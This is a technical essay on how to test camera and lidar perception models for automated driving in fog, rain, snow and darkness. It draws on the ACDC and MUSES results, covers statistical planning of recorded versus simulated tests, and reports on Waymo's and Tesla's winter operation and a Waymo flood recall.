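Clear and foggy datasets contain different scenes even when the same sensors record them. Bad weather changes the traffic, the people and the ground, and testers often have to record it in different places and months from clear weather. A model's score can therefore fall, or even rise, for reasons that have little to do with how much the weather degrades the sensor data.

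### How bad weather changes the street

In heavy rain or snow, some people stay at home. Those who go out may wear hoods and thick coats or carry umbrellas, so their outlines differ from those a detector has learned. Drivers go more slowly and leave larger gaps. Wet roads reflect cars and street lamps, and snow covers kerbs and lane markings. These changes can make a test harder or easier. An umbrella may hide a pedestrian's head, but with less traffic, fewer cars hide one another.

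Simulated snow on a photograph of a sunny street usually leaves out all of these changes.

Changes to the ground alone can cost a model a lot. Sakaridis and colleagues give scores for each class for DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC (intersection over union, in percent):

| Class | Clear | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | 48.2 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Terrain (grass and soil) | 56.7 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
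| Vegetation | 82.8 | 87.3 | 76.5 |
| Car | 79.2 | 76.2 | 73.7 |

In rain, the model's score for sidewalk falls by almost half, while its score for vegetation is higher than in clear weather. In snow, it hardly ever recognises terrain, presumably because the grass is covered. Road, sidewalk and terrain are 3 of the 19 classes, but they account for about half of the total loss in rain and two-fifths of it in snow. This suggests that rain and snow don't mainly blur the image, since blur should affect cars and vegetation as much as the ground. The comparison is rough, because the clear images come from the routes of all four conditions, and the rainy routes may have had less grass.

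Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same confusions in their paper on *ICM*, a method for adapting models to bad weather. Snow makes sidewalks and terrain hard to tell apart, and a sidewalk wet with rain is easy to mistake for road.

A few simulations now change the ground as well. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds wet surfaces along with falling rain. Training with its simulated rain raised the segmentation network GCNet's score on ACDC's real rain images from 35.5 to 39.3 percent mIoU, but lowered its score on clear Cityscapes images from 71.6 to 70.3. A second score, which gives more weight to classes that cover more pixels, rose from 72.4 to 78.6 in real rain, so the gain is probably largest on big surfaces such as the road. These figures come from a single training run, and they don't separate the benefit of the wet surfaces from that of the falling rain.

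### Splitting the drop in two

Testers often compare a model's score on a clear dataset, A, with its score on a bad-weather dataset, B. If B also has clear images, the drop splits into two parts:

(A clear − B bad) = (A clear − B clear) + (B clear − B bad)

The equation always holds, because B's clear score cancels out. The first part includes the effects of everything that differs between the datasets in good weather, such as the camera, the country and the labelling. The second includes the effects of the weather and anything else that changed between B's clear and bad-weather recordings.

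The extended ACDC paper of 2024 has the figures for DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes:

| Comparison | Scores (mIoU) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes to clear ACDC | 65.1 to 51.7 | 13.4 |
| Clear ACDC to bad-weather ACDC | 51.7 to 38.0 | 13.7 |
| Clear Cityscapes to bad-weather ACDC | 65.1 to 38.0 | 27.1 |

A tester without the middle score would blame the weather for all 27.1 points, about twice too many. (This assumes that all three scores belong to the same trained model, which seems likely but isn't stated outright.)

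The 13.7-point difference also reflects more than weather. Sakaridis and colleagues scored 500 clear images and 2,000 bad-weather ones, and they changed the camera's mounting for fog, rain and snow. Annotators labelled the clear images in a single stage but took a second look at the bad-weather ones.

The split also depends on the model. SegFormer, a newer network, scores 68.4 percent on clear ACDC images and 56.8 percent in bad weather, a drop of 11.6 points. So we can't assume that HRNet's 45-point drop splits in half as DeepLabv2's does. Working out HRNet's split would require its score on the clear ACDC images, which Sakaridis and colleagues don't list.

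A good part of the drop from clear to bad-weather images comes from the model's unfamiliarity with bad weather, which training can remove. In the ACDC paper, a DeepLabv2 model trained and tested on clear ACDC images scored 62.5, and one trained and tested on bad-weather ACDC images scored 55.3. This gap of 7.2 points is about half of the 13.7 points that the Cityscapes-trained model lost. For SegFormer, the same change in training shrinks the gap from 11.6 to 4.6 points. The bad-weather models had 1,600 training images and the clear-weather models only 800, so the remaining gaps would probably be somewhat larger with equal numbers.

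### What matched routes hold constant

The second part of the split is only useful if B's clear and bad-weather images show similar places. ACDC's test images contain about 2.7 people each, but its training and validation images contain only 1.2, probably because Sakaridis and colleagues took the three sets from separate areas. If a tester compared clear images from one of these areas with foggy images from another, the number of pedestrians could double or halve for reasons unrelated to fog.

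ACDC and MUSES avoid this by repeating routes, so buildings, junctions, signs and road width stay nearly the same in both recordings.

GPS matching aligns places but not the traffic in them. In their paper on *LiDSeg*, a method for segmentation in bad weather, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) call perfectly aligned pairs nearly impossible, because nobody can record the same traffic in two kinds of weather at once. Parked cars may also move between drives. The two drives may even fall in different seasons. The MUSES recordings ran from November to July, so a tree that is bare in a snowy image may have leaves in the matching clear one. ACDC requires clear days to have no snow on the ground, so the second drive along a snowy route could happen only after the snow had melted.

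Leta and colleagues trained their model first on Foggy Cityscapes, whose clear and foggy images align exactly. DDRNet, a small, fast segmentation network, scores 77.8 percent on the clear images and 56.1 percent in the densest simulated fog, and a change of scene can't explain any of that 21.7-point drop. The method assumes that weather leaves the fixed parts of a scene unchanged, which is true of simulated fog but not of snow covering a lawn.

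A tester can combine the two approaches by adding simulated fog to the clear images from a matched route. Suppose a model scores 60 on the clear images, 48 on the same images with simulated fog, and 40 on real foggy images from the same route. The simulated fog accounts for 12 of the 20 points lost. The other 8 come from effects of fog that the software doesn't imitate, errors in the simulated density, or changes in the scene.

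Driving the route twice in clear weather, on different days, shows roughly how much the scene alone can change the score. If the clear drives score 60 and 57 and the bad-weather drive scores 52, then 3 points of the drop from 60 to 52 could easily be ordinary variation in traffic and light. Few teams are likely to budget for a third drive, but the second clear drive needs no rare weather, and even a small labelled sample from it would be informative.

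ACDC has public labels for 1,003 clear images and their bad-weather counterparts, about 250 pairs for each condition. A tester whose model has never trained on ACDC can use these pairs to score each condition separately. The published clear-weather score of 51.7 combines the routes for all four conditions, so it can't be used to tell whether the fog routes are harder than the snow routes in clear weather.

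### Why a detector can score higher in snow

The limits of matched routes are easiest to see in object detection. Sakaridis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes and measured its AP on ACDC, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by half:

| ACDC images | All classes | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 25.9 | 22.1 | 45.4 |
| Fog | 19.7 | 18.2 | 46.2 |
| Night | 14.4 | 19.0 | 27.3 |
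| Rain | 23.9 | 23.1 | 66.2 |
| Snow | 29.2 | 33.4 | 66.8 |

The detector scores more than 20 points higher for cars in rain and snow than on a clear day. A second detector, FCOS, shows the same pattern, scoring 50.6 for cars in clear weather and about 68 in rain and snow. The unfamiliar camera can't be the reason, because training Faster R-CNN on ACDC's own clear images raises its score for cars in clear weather only to 49.0. Comparing all the bad-weather images with all the clear ones evens out the differences between routes, but the score for cars is still 6.5 points higher in bad weather.

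On the same datasets, DeepLabv2 segments cars slightly worse in rain and snow than in clear weather. Segmentation scores depend mostly on large, near cars, while detection scores give small, distant cars equal weight. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two scores is that the clear images contain many more labeled small, distant cars, which annotators can see on a clear day but often can't in snow. S2R-Bench may have a similar problem, since its scenes are unmatched and a lidar detector also appears to do better in snow.

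A mix of easier objects can hide a loss completely. In this invented example, fog makes a detector worse at finding both near and far pedestrians, yet the overall result doesn't change:

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians found | 90% | 80% |
| Far pedestrians found | 50% | 30% |
| Share of labelled pedestrians who are near | 50% | 80% |
| All labelled pedestrians found | 70% | 70% |

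To correct for this, the tester applies the clear-weather mix to the foggy results. With half of the pedestrians near and half far, the detector would find 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent in fog. This is a loss of 15 points, which did not appear in the uncorrected comparison because the foggy recordings had an easier mix.

The same correction works for other properties that testers can measure, such as the type of road or how much of a person is hidden, but it needs enough labelled objects in every group. It also can't account for pedestrians who are unlabelled because the fog hid them completely.

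For segmentation, the tester can compare fixed classes such as road, building and traffic sign on matched images, and report cars and people separately. Between the clear and bad-weather images in ACDC, DeepLabv2's score falls by 40 points for sky but only 4 for people. The drop for sky is much easier to interpret because matched images show roughly the same patch of sky, while the people in them are different and at different distances.

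### What HRNet's fall and recovery mean for choosing a model

The ACDC experiments of 2021 included a reversal that matters to anyone who picks a model from a ranking. HRNet was among the best segmentation networks on Cityscapes at the time. This is how it compared with three older ones on ACDC's bad-weather images (mIoU):

| Model | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 65.3 |
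| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 75.0 |

Training on ACDC instead of Cityscapes moves HRNet from last of the four models to first and reverses the order of four of the six pairs. RefineNet goes from leading by 2 points to trailing HRNet by almost 10.

Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet is powerful enough to overfit to Cityscapes, learning features peculiar to that dataset. To test this, they trained it on both Cityscapes and ACDC. It scored 81.2 percent on Cityscapes and 74.8 percent on ACDC, about as well as or better than versions trained on each dataset alone. So the network can handle both, and its low score of 35.3 percent comes from its training data.

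This doesn't show which features of Cityscapes HRNet had learned too well, which could be clear weather, German streets or the look of one camera. HRNet's score on clear ACDC images is missing, but it would help separate these causes. A score near 70 would point to the weather. If the score were near 40, most of the problem would come from the camera and the place, and a tester would be wrong to call HRNet weak in bad weather.

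Which column matters to a developer depends on whether they plan to train on bad-weather data. The first column applies if they will use a model without such training, in which case HRNet's Cityscapes rank is a poor reason to choose it. If they have a few thousand labelled bad-weather images to train on, the second column is more relevant. Public rankings on ACDC mostly list models trained on its labels, so they are useful in the second case but can mislead developers in the first.

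Panoptic-DeepLab, which labels pixels and separates objects, shows a reversal like HRNet's. When trained on Cityscapes, it came last of four models of its kind on ACDC's bad-weather images, with a panoptic quality of 4.7. When trained on ACDC, it came second with 49.4. But Mask2Former, a newer network, came first both times.

Models trained without ACDC labels have since improved much more than models trained with them. HRNet's 75.0 is still competitive among models trained with the labels. The extended ACDC paper lists 78.4 for ViT-Adapter, the best of its six models, and in November 2026 Leta and colleagues reported 75.1 for a network far smaller than HRNet. Among models trained without the labels, a large Mask2Former that Brödermann and colleagues trained only on Cityscapes scored 65.7, 30 points above HRNet. *ICM* reaches 75.7 with Cityscapes labels and unlabelled ACDC images, slightly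 more than HRNet achieved with ACDC labels. HyperAI's online ranking, *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*, lists scores as high as 78.8 but doesn't show which methods trained on ACDC images.

Much of this progress probably comes from pretraining on very large image collections, which makes a model less dependent on any one driving dataset. A modern model may therefore be less likely to fail as badly as HRNet did. The same Mask2Former drops 18 points from Cityscapes to ACDC, while HRNet drops 45.

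A model that scores well on ACDC may score lower on bad-weather recordings from another car. When Brödermann and colleagues trained Mask2Former on ACDC, it scored 76.3 percent there but 66.9 on MUSES, although both datasets come from Switzerland and use the same classes. A version trained on MUSES scored 77.1 on MUSES and 72.0 on ACDC. MUSES has a larger share of night images, and its annotators labelled more of the difficult regions, so the 9-point drop has several causes.

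### Can one condition stand in for another?

Although fog, rain, snow and darkness all reduce contrast, the ACDC cross-condition experiment gives little support for generalizing test results between night and the other three conditions. DeepLabv3+ trained on fog scores 68.7 percent in fog and 40.7 percent at night.

A version trained on night images reaches only 59.2 at night, so about 9.5 of those 28 points would remain even with the right training data. The other 18.5 come from training on fog instead of night images.

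Night images prepare a model for other conditions better than the reverse:

| Other condition | Trained on it, tested at night | Trained on night, tested on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 40.7 | 58.5 |
| Rain | 46.0 | 55.6 |
| Snow | 38.0 | 49.6 |

Transfer among the daytime conditions is better and works about equally well in both directions. Leta and colleagues found a related difference in the images. In fog, rain and snow, the change from a clear image to a degraded one is similar across channels, with a correlation above 0.8, compared with only about 0.5 at night.

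The remaining gap of 9.5 points between fog and night is partly due to differences in the scenes, not just darkness. Trucks and terrain account for more than half of it. Trucks score 69.3 in fog and 8.3 at night, and terrain scores 74.6 and 30.3. Without these two classes, the averages would be 68.3 in fog and 63.9 at night. Training on all four conditions together raises the night score for trucks to 24.7, so the 400 night images used for training probably contain too few trucks to learn from. Since mIoU weights every class equally, a shortage of trucks can lower the average enough to be mistaken for an effect of darkness.

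Real images may be more useful than simulated ones even when they show the wrong condition. A model trained on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes scores 45.6 percent in ACDC's real fog, slightly below the 46.4 percent of RefineNet trained on clear Cityscapes images. GCMA, a model adapted with night images from Dark Zurich, scores 52.4 percent in the same fog, though its training included no fog. This may again be an effect of the scene and not the weather, because Dark Zurich and ACDC both show Swiss streets. Adding unlabelled real fog images from the Zurich area to the simulated ones also raised the score, to 51.2 percent.

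For testing, how the models rank matters more than how they were trained. ACDC compares five segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, and DeepLabv2 ranks last in fog but first at night. A developer with only foggy recordings would have rejected the model that performs best at night. The rankings in rain and snow are much more similar, with RefineNet first and DeepLabv3+ second in both. If a team can record only two conditions, night and one of the daytime conditions are therefore a better choice than rain and snow.

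## Dividing a test budget between recorded and simulated data

Simulated tests are so cheap that a tester with a fixed budget can afford nearly any number of them, so most of the planning concerns which recorded images to label. A workable order is:

1. Write down the decision the test has to support, including the score, the limit and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Run simulated corruptions at many settings to find where the model may fall short.
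3. Label a small recorded set for every condition, even those in which simulation found no problem.
4. Compare the recorded results with the simulated ones.
5. Spend the remaining labelling hours where the decision is still open, starting where the simulation was most wrong or a failure would do the most harm.

A team might allow a detector to be used in fog only if it misses fewer than 20 percent of road users within 50 metres. Writing down this criterion before choosing data lets the team rule out unsuitable datasets. For example, the current release of FogDrive by Panwar and colleagues labels only four-wheeled vehicles, so it can't support a decision about pedestrians.

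### Screening many settings

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents ALONSO, a program that finds where a detector fails without testing every combination of fog, rain and low light. With nine strengths of each, there are 729 combinations. The detector passes a combination if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.65.

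ALONSO alters labelled KITTI images at a few settings and runs the detector on them. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar scores, then estimates the other scores and their uncertainty. ALONSO next tests the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about which settings in the grid pass or fail. It stopped after 69 tests on average, and in 188 of 190 runs it had misclassified at most 5 percent of the failing settings and at most 5 percent of the passing ones. Choosing settings at random achieved this in only 44 runs.

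Screening results apply only to the detector tested. YOLO11s has the highest F1 of three detectors on clear images (0.782), but it is the only one to fail at the strongest low-light setting in fog with 100-metre visibility. Using one detector's pass-and-fail map for another made 34.5 percent of the decisions wrong, so a tester has to repeat the screening for each new model. It is unknown whether the maps hold in natural weather on new routes. A failure in the screening is a good reason to look for recorded data, but a pass is only weak evidence that the detector is safe.

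### A small recorded set for each condition

Suppose the tester labels 300 road users per condition, ten from each of 30 recordings. Objects in one recording share the same fog, street and light, so they provide less information than 300 independent objects. The usual correction, explained in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026), is the design effect:

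1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of objects per recording and ρ is the correlation between results within a recording. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 objects are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which the tester should replace with an estimate from the recordings.

The method of calculating the margin of error matters too. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that the textbook interval is among the least accurate for small samples and high scores. For a recall of 88 percent on 30 cases, it runs from 76 to almost 100 percent, while the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 72 to 96. For grouped data, the calculation also has to use the reduced sample size and allow for the number of groups. This invented example does both:

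| Condition | Missed in simulation | Missed in recordings | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 11% | 10% | 6 to 16% |
| Snow | 17% | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Fog | 12% | 21% | 15 to 28% |
| Night | 15% | 34% | 27 to 42% |

If the limit is 20 percent, the detector passes in rain and fails at night. More night labels wouldn't change that decision, even though the simulation was least accurate at night, so the money would be better spent on improving the detector. Whether the detector passes in snow and fog is still undecided. Fog should probably come first, because the simulation found far too few misses and the screening may have wrongly passed many foggy settings. A tester might still start with snow if the vehicle will encounter much more of it.

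The fog set needs about 146 images if each shows about two road users, the average for foggy images in MUSES. Labelling them would take nearly 700 hours at 4.7 hours per image.

### How many objects a comparison needs

Telling two miss rates apart takes much more data. The standard formula for the number of independent objects in each group, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend to studies that use predictions, is

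n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For miss rates of 20 and 25 percent, n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

The simplest way to allow for grouping is to multiply this number by the design effect (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*). With ten objects per recording and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 2,070 objects from 207 recordings.

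Suppose the tester wants to know whether fog raises the miss rate from 20 to 25 percent. The table uses the average numbers of road users in MUSES, its labelling time for fog and the Cityscapes labelling time for clear weather:

| | Fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Road users needed | 2,070 | 2,070 |
| Road users per image | 2.06 | 9.56 |
| Images | 1,005 | 217 |
| Labelling hours per image | 4.7 | 1.5 |
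| Total hours | 4,720 | 325 |

Labelling every pixel would take about 5,000 hours in total, or three years of work for one person. Drawing only boxes would take less time. But a test of pedestrians alone needs many more images. If people make up 17.7 percent of road users, as they do among the labelled objects in the X-CAR set, the fog group grows to about 5,700 images, far more than the fog images in ACDC, IDD-AW and MUSES combined.

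Comparing two detectors takes much less recorded data than measuring the effect of fog, because both detectors can run on the same images. Suppose one misses 25 percent of objects, the other misses 20 percent, and both miss the same 15 percent. They then disagree on 15 percent of objects, and the formula for paired data gives about 460 independent objects in total, compared with 1,090 in each of two separate groups.

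### Using simulated results to sharpen a real estimate

Simulated results can also reduce the number of recordings needed to estimate a real miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of the road users in a small set of foggy recordings. In simulated fog on the same stretches of road it misses 15 percent, but over a much larger set of similar stretches it misses only 12 percent. The small set was apparently harder than average, so the tester should lower the real estimate:

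combined estimate = real result + λ × (simulated result on the large set − simulated result on the small set)

With a weight λ of 0.5, this gives 20 + 0.5 × (12 − 15) = 18.5 percent. The simulated fog can be too thin or too thick overall without biasing the estimate, because the calculation uses only the difference between two simulated results. Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea, usually with a model's predictions in place of the simulated results.

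Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply control variates to driving tests. With n pairs of real and simulated results, k further simulated results and the best weight, the share of the variance that remains is

1 − r² × k / (k + n)

Here r is the correlation between the real and simulated results within the pairs. However many simulated results the tester adds, the remaining share can't fall below 1 − r². If each recording counts as one sample, the 207 recordings from the fog comparison shrink as follows, provided that r is the same in both groups:

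| r | Variance left at best | Recordings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 188 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 155 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 106 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 39 |

A simulation can closely match real results and still save few labels. Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of objects in real fog. In simulated fog, it misses 60 percent of those same objects and 10 percent of the objects it found in real fog. The simulated miss rate is then also 20 percent, and the two tests agree on 84 percent of objects. But by the formula of Chen and colleagues for yes-or-no results, the correlation r is only 0.5, so the simulation saves at most a quarter of the labels.

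Luo and colleagues achieved much larger savings on real driving logs. Their simulator reconstructed recorded scenes, and the measurements included the distance to the nearest vehicle. At intersections, 138 real results paired with simulated ones, plus 781 further simulated results, gave an estimate as precise as 807 real results alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, probably because the simulator started from the same traffic. Weather tests are unlikely to come close to that correlation. When the team compared a walking robot with its simulation, the correlation was 0.07, and using the simulation barely reduced the number of real results needed.

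Other studies reported smaller savings. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, needed 20 to 25 percent fewer real trials of a robot arm, though in one case the simulation differed too much from reality to help. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, removed the need for pairs by training a network to predict real results from whatever related data exist. American test results reduced the variance of an estimate for German roads by 15 to 20 percent, and results from five earlier versions of a driving policy reduced the variance of an estimate for the latest version by 38.4 percent. Both tests measured planned driving, not object detection in bad weather.

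For a fog test, each pair could be a recording made in real fog and a clear-weather recording of the same route with simulated fog added. The tester would compare miss rates for whole stretches of road, not individual pedestrians, because the traffic differs between the two recordings. Alternatively, a model such as SAM3 could label all of the unlabelled recordings of real fog, and people could label a random sample to correct the model's errors. Then r would measure how well the misses counted against the model's labels match those counted against human labels.

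The r in these formulas is the correlation within a single detector, between its misses in the real test and its misses on the same objects in the simulated one. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the correlation across models instead. If three detectors miss 10, 20 and 30 percent of objects in both real and simulated fog, the correlation across detectors is 1. But if the objects each detector misses in one test are unrelated to those it misses in the other, the correlation within each detector is 0, and the simulation can't make any of the three estimates more precise. Putting the measured correlation for snow, 0.867, into 1 − r² would give a saving of 75 percent that the evidence doesn't support.

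A weak simulation can make the estimate worse, because the tester has to work out the weight from the same few recordings. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed results, the simulation helps only if r exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), which is 0.19 with 30 recordings. The threshold rises to 0.28 if the tester uses separate halves of the data for the weight and the estimate to avoid overconfident margins of error.

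The best mix also depends on cost. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) gives a rule for dividing a fixed budget: the number of cheap samples per labelled one should grow with the square root of the cost ratio. In the example with r = 0.5, if a labelled result costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the tester should buy about six simulated results for each labelled one. This lowers the variance by about 16 percent for the same money, compared with 25 percent if simulations were free. If the team must record and label new clear images for the simulation, the saving may disappear.

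*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this kind of budget planning to several cheap measurements of different quality. Its method shifts to the more accurate ones as the budget grows. Someone testing perception in bad weather could use it to choose between simple fog overlays and a detailed simulator, though the paper's experiments are on language models.

### How plans go wrong

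Test corruptions lose their predictive value once a developer trains on them or keeps adjusting a model until it does well on them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) found that training methods that had improved scores on the standard image corruptions gave significantly less robustness on new corruptions that looked different. Recorded test sets also lose their predictive value if developers consult them often. Brödermann and colleagues withhold the MUSES test labels and score submissions themselves, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test set. But a tester who receives only overall scores can't calculate r, so the pairs have to come from data with public labels.

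An average miss rate can hide poor performance in one condition. A detector that misses 10 percent of road users in rain, 12 percent in snow, 14 percent in fog and 40 percent at night averages 19 percent and would pass a 20 percent limit. Testers should apply the limit to each condition separately.

Labelling more objects from the same few recordings soon stops helping. The table shows what it takes to tell 20 from 25 percent when the correlation within recordings is 0.1:

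| Objects per recording | Objects per group | Recordings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,530 | 305 |
| 10 | 2,070 | 207 |
| 50 | 6,440 | 129 |
| 200 | 22,800 | 114 |

The tester needs about 110 recordings per group even with unlimited objects in each recording, because a recording provides at most as much information as 1 / ρ = 10 independent objects. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* describes the same limit in medical trials. With 20 recordings per group, a tester could reliably distinguish a 20 percent miss rate only from one of about 32 percent or more. By this calculation, the 75 CADC sequences are equivalent to at most 750 independent objects, and probably fewer, since they come from only three days.

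The visibility equivalent to severity 3 also depends on how far away the object is. At that severity, the standard fog overlay matches real fog with a visibility of about 48 metres for a car 20 metres away, and about 240 metres for a car 100 metres away. A safety case that equates severity 3 with "moderate fog" could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the density of the simulated fog.

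Physical units can also mislead if nobody measures the actual conditions. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from an outdoor test field where artificial rain set to 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour averaged 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. It also describes a chamber test in which a lidar lost points as the rain grew heavier but regained some at the highest setting, apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles, which changed the drops. In the paper's own 2.4 by 7.2 metre rain field, the two most realistic test paths were equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour of real rain.

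### What a test report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report which decision the results support and how far to trust them. It should state:

- the decision, limit and score, and whether the team fixed them before testing;
- the model version, its confidence threshold and its training data, including any simulated weather;
- the sensors, their settings and where they were mounted;
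- for each recorded condition, the number of days, places, recordings, images and labelled objects of each class, and how the team selected them;
- how annotators made the labels, and how the test treats objects hidden by the weather;
- the measured visibility or precipitation rate, or a plain statement that nobody measured it;
- for simulated data, the software version and its settings in physical units where these exist;
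- for artificial rain, the three values that Xia and colleagues propose: the equivalent real intensity along the test path, its uncertainty, and a score for how closely the sizes and speeds of the drops match real rain;
- the clear-weather score from the same routes and sensors;
- a separate result for every condition, including the worst, with a margin of error that allows for grouping, such as the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024);
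- for any estimate that combines real and simulated results, the number of pairs, their correlation, the weight and the estimate from real data alone;
- the conditions the team did not test.

Explaining how the team selected the recordings is especially important for a combined estimate, because Luo and colleagues' method assumes that both the real and simulated samples represent the conditions of interest. If the pairs come from ACDC's recordings of intense weather, simulation could make the estimated miss rate more precise but not more representative of an ordinary foggy morning.

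## From benchmark results to vehicles on the road

A miss rate doesn't measure how often a vehicle will crash, even if it is representative of an ordinary foggy morning. Benchmarks mostly score images one at a time, but a moving vehicle records the same pedestrian many times, often with several sensors, and can slow down or stop. Whether it stops in time depends on many factors that perception tests don't measure.

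### From a missed detection to a crash

Tracking software links detections across frames, so it can follow an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses 20 percent of the pedestrians in each. If the misses are independent, the chance that a pedestrian goes undetected for five frames in a row (half a second) is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, so the single-frame rate greatly overstates the danger. If the detector instead misses the same fifth of the pedestrians every time, perhaps those in dark coats, the single-frame rate is still 20 percent, but tracking can't help those pedestrians. Fog and darkness probably cause many lasting misses, because a faint pedestrian stays faint until the car is close.

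The single-frame rate can also understate the risk. For example, a car is driving at 50 km/h on a wet road towards a pedestrian 70 metres away, whom fog hides until the last 25 metres. At a steady speed, the camera would take about 50 frames before the car reached the pedestrian. Annotators can label the pedestrian only in the last 18, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them, so its miss rate is zero. But the car needs about 27 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If the fog were simulated and the labels came from the clear scene, the same drive would produce 32 misses in 50 frames, a miss rate of 64 percent. Neither miss rate shows that the car could have stopped easily from 30 km/h.

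Grip matters as much as speed. The stopping distance is v t + v² / (2 μ g), where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and typical values for friction, this gives:

| Surface | μ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Stopping distance from 30 km/h | Top speed for stopping within 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
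| Dry road | 0.7 | 21 m | 9 m | 55 km/h |
| Wet road | 0.5 | 27 m | 11 m | 48 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 46 m | 18 m | 36 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 105 m | 40 m | 24 km/h |

A detector that reliably finds pedestrians at 25 metres is therefore good enough for a car travelling at 45 km/h in rain but not in snow. A tester can work out a safe speed from the detection distance, but not from AP or mIoU.

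Combining sensors helps most when they fail at different times. If a camera and a lidar each miss 20 percent of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian only 4 percent of the time. If fog hides the same pedestrians from both sensors, that figure rises to 20 percent. The risk also depends on whether a car can clean its sensors. The MUSES team wiped its sensor windows regularly, so scores on that dataset apply to cars that can keep theirs clean.

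A vehicle can also be designed not to drive when conditions are too bad. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. To stay within that domain, the system has to detect when the weather gets too bad or its sensors stop working properly. The ACDC results give some reason to doubt that systems can do this, because RefineNet's confidence was a poor guide to which parts of a night image were unreadable.

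### How Waymo and Tesla approach winter

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for snow, and the rest of this paragraph relies on that account. Its cars have driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. On closed courses, engineers test extreme situations such as losing traction on ice. They use simulation year-round to prepare for rare events such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. One picture shows a car in a snow chamber.

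Waymo says that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. An automated cleaning system with heating elements keeps the sensors clear. These features address the gaps between a perception score and safe driving, but the company gives no figures for how well they work. It also doesn't break down the snowy miles by intensity or report how closely its simulations match real snow.

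Waymo is preparing to launch in Toronto. It says on its page for the city that it is building its sixth-generation system to operate safely in diverse weather, and that its sensors cover up to 300 metres "day or night, rain or shine". Not all of those sensors can reach that far in thick fog. By the earlier calculation, a lidar that reaches 354 metres in clear air could not detect a car beyond 37 metres when visibility is 50 metres. Experts quoted by Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, think Waymo can solve the problem of snow, but that it will need more training data and time.

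Waymo will face winter in Detroit alongside Tesla, whose robotaxis had appeared on the city's streets by November 2026. According to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla uses only cameras to make large fleets more affordable. Radar was the most reliable sensor in Sezgin and colleagues' test hall, so a car with only cameras lacks a useful backup. But that experiment used one radar, one car and distances of up to 20 metres, so it doesn't show how either company's complete system performs. A winter in the same city could provide a better comparison if both companies published their mileage and incidents by type of weather.

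### Flooded roads in San Antonio and San Francisco

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected flood water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The detection would have counted as a success on a perception benchmark, but the car was wrong to keep going.

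Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless systems. On the day of the incident, it had already changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it submitted the report on 6 May.

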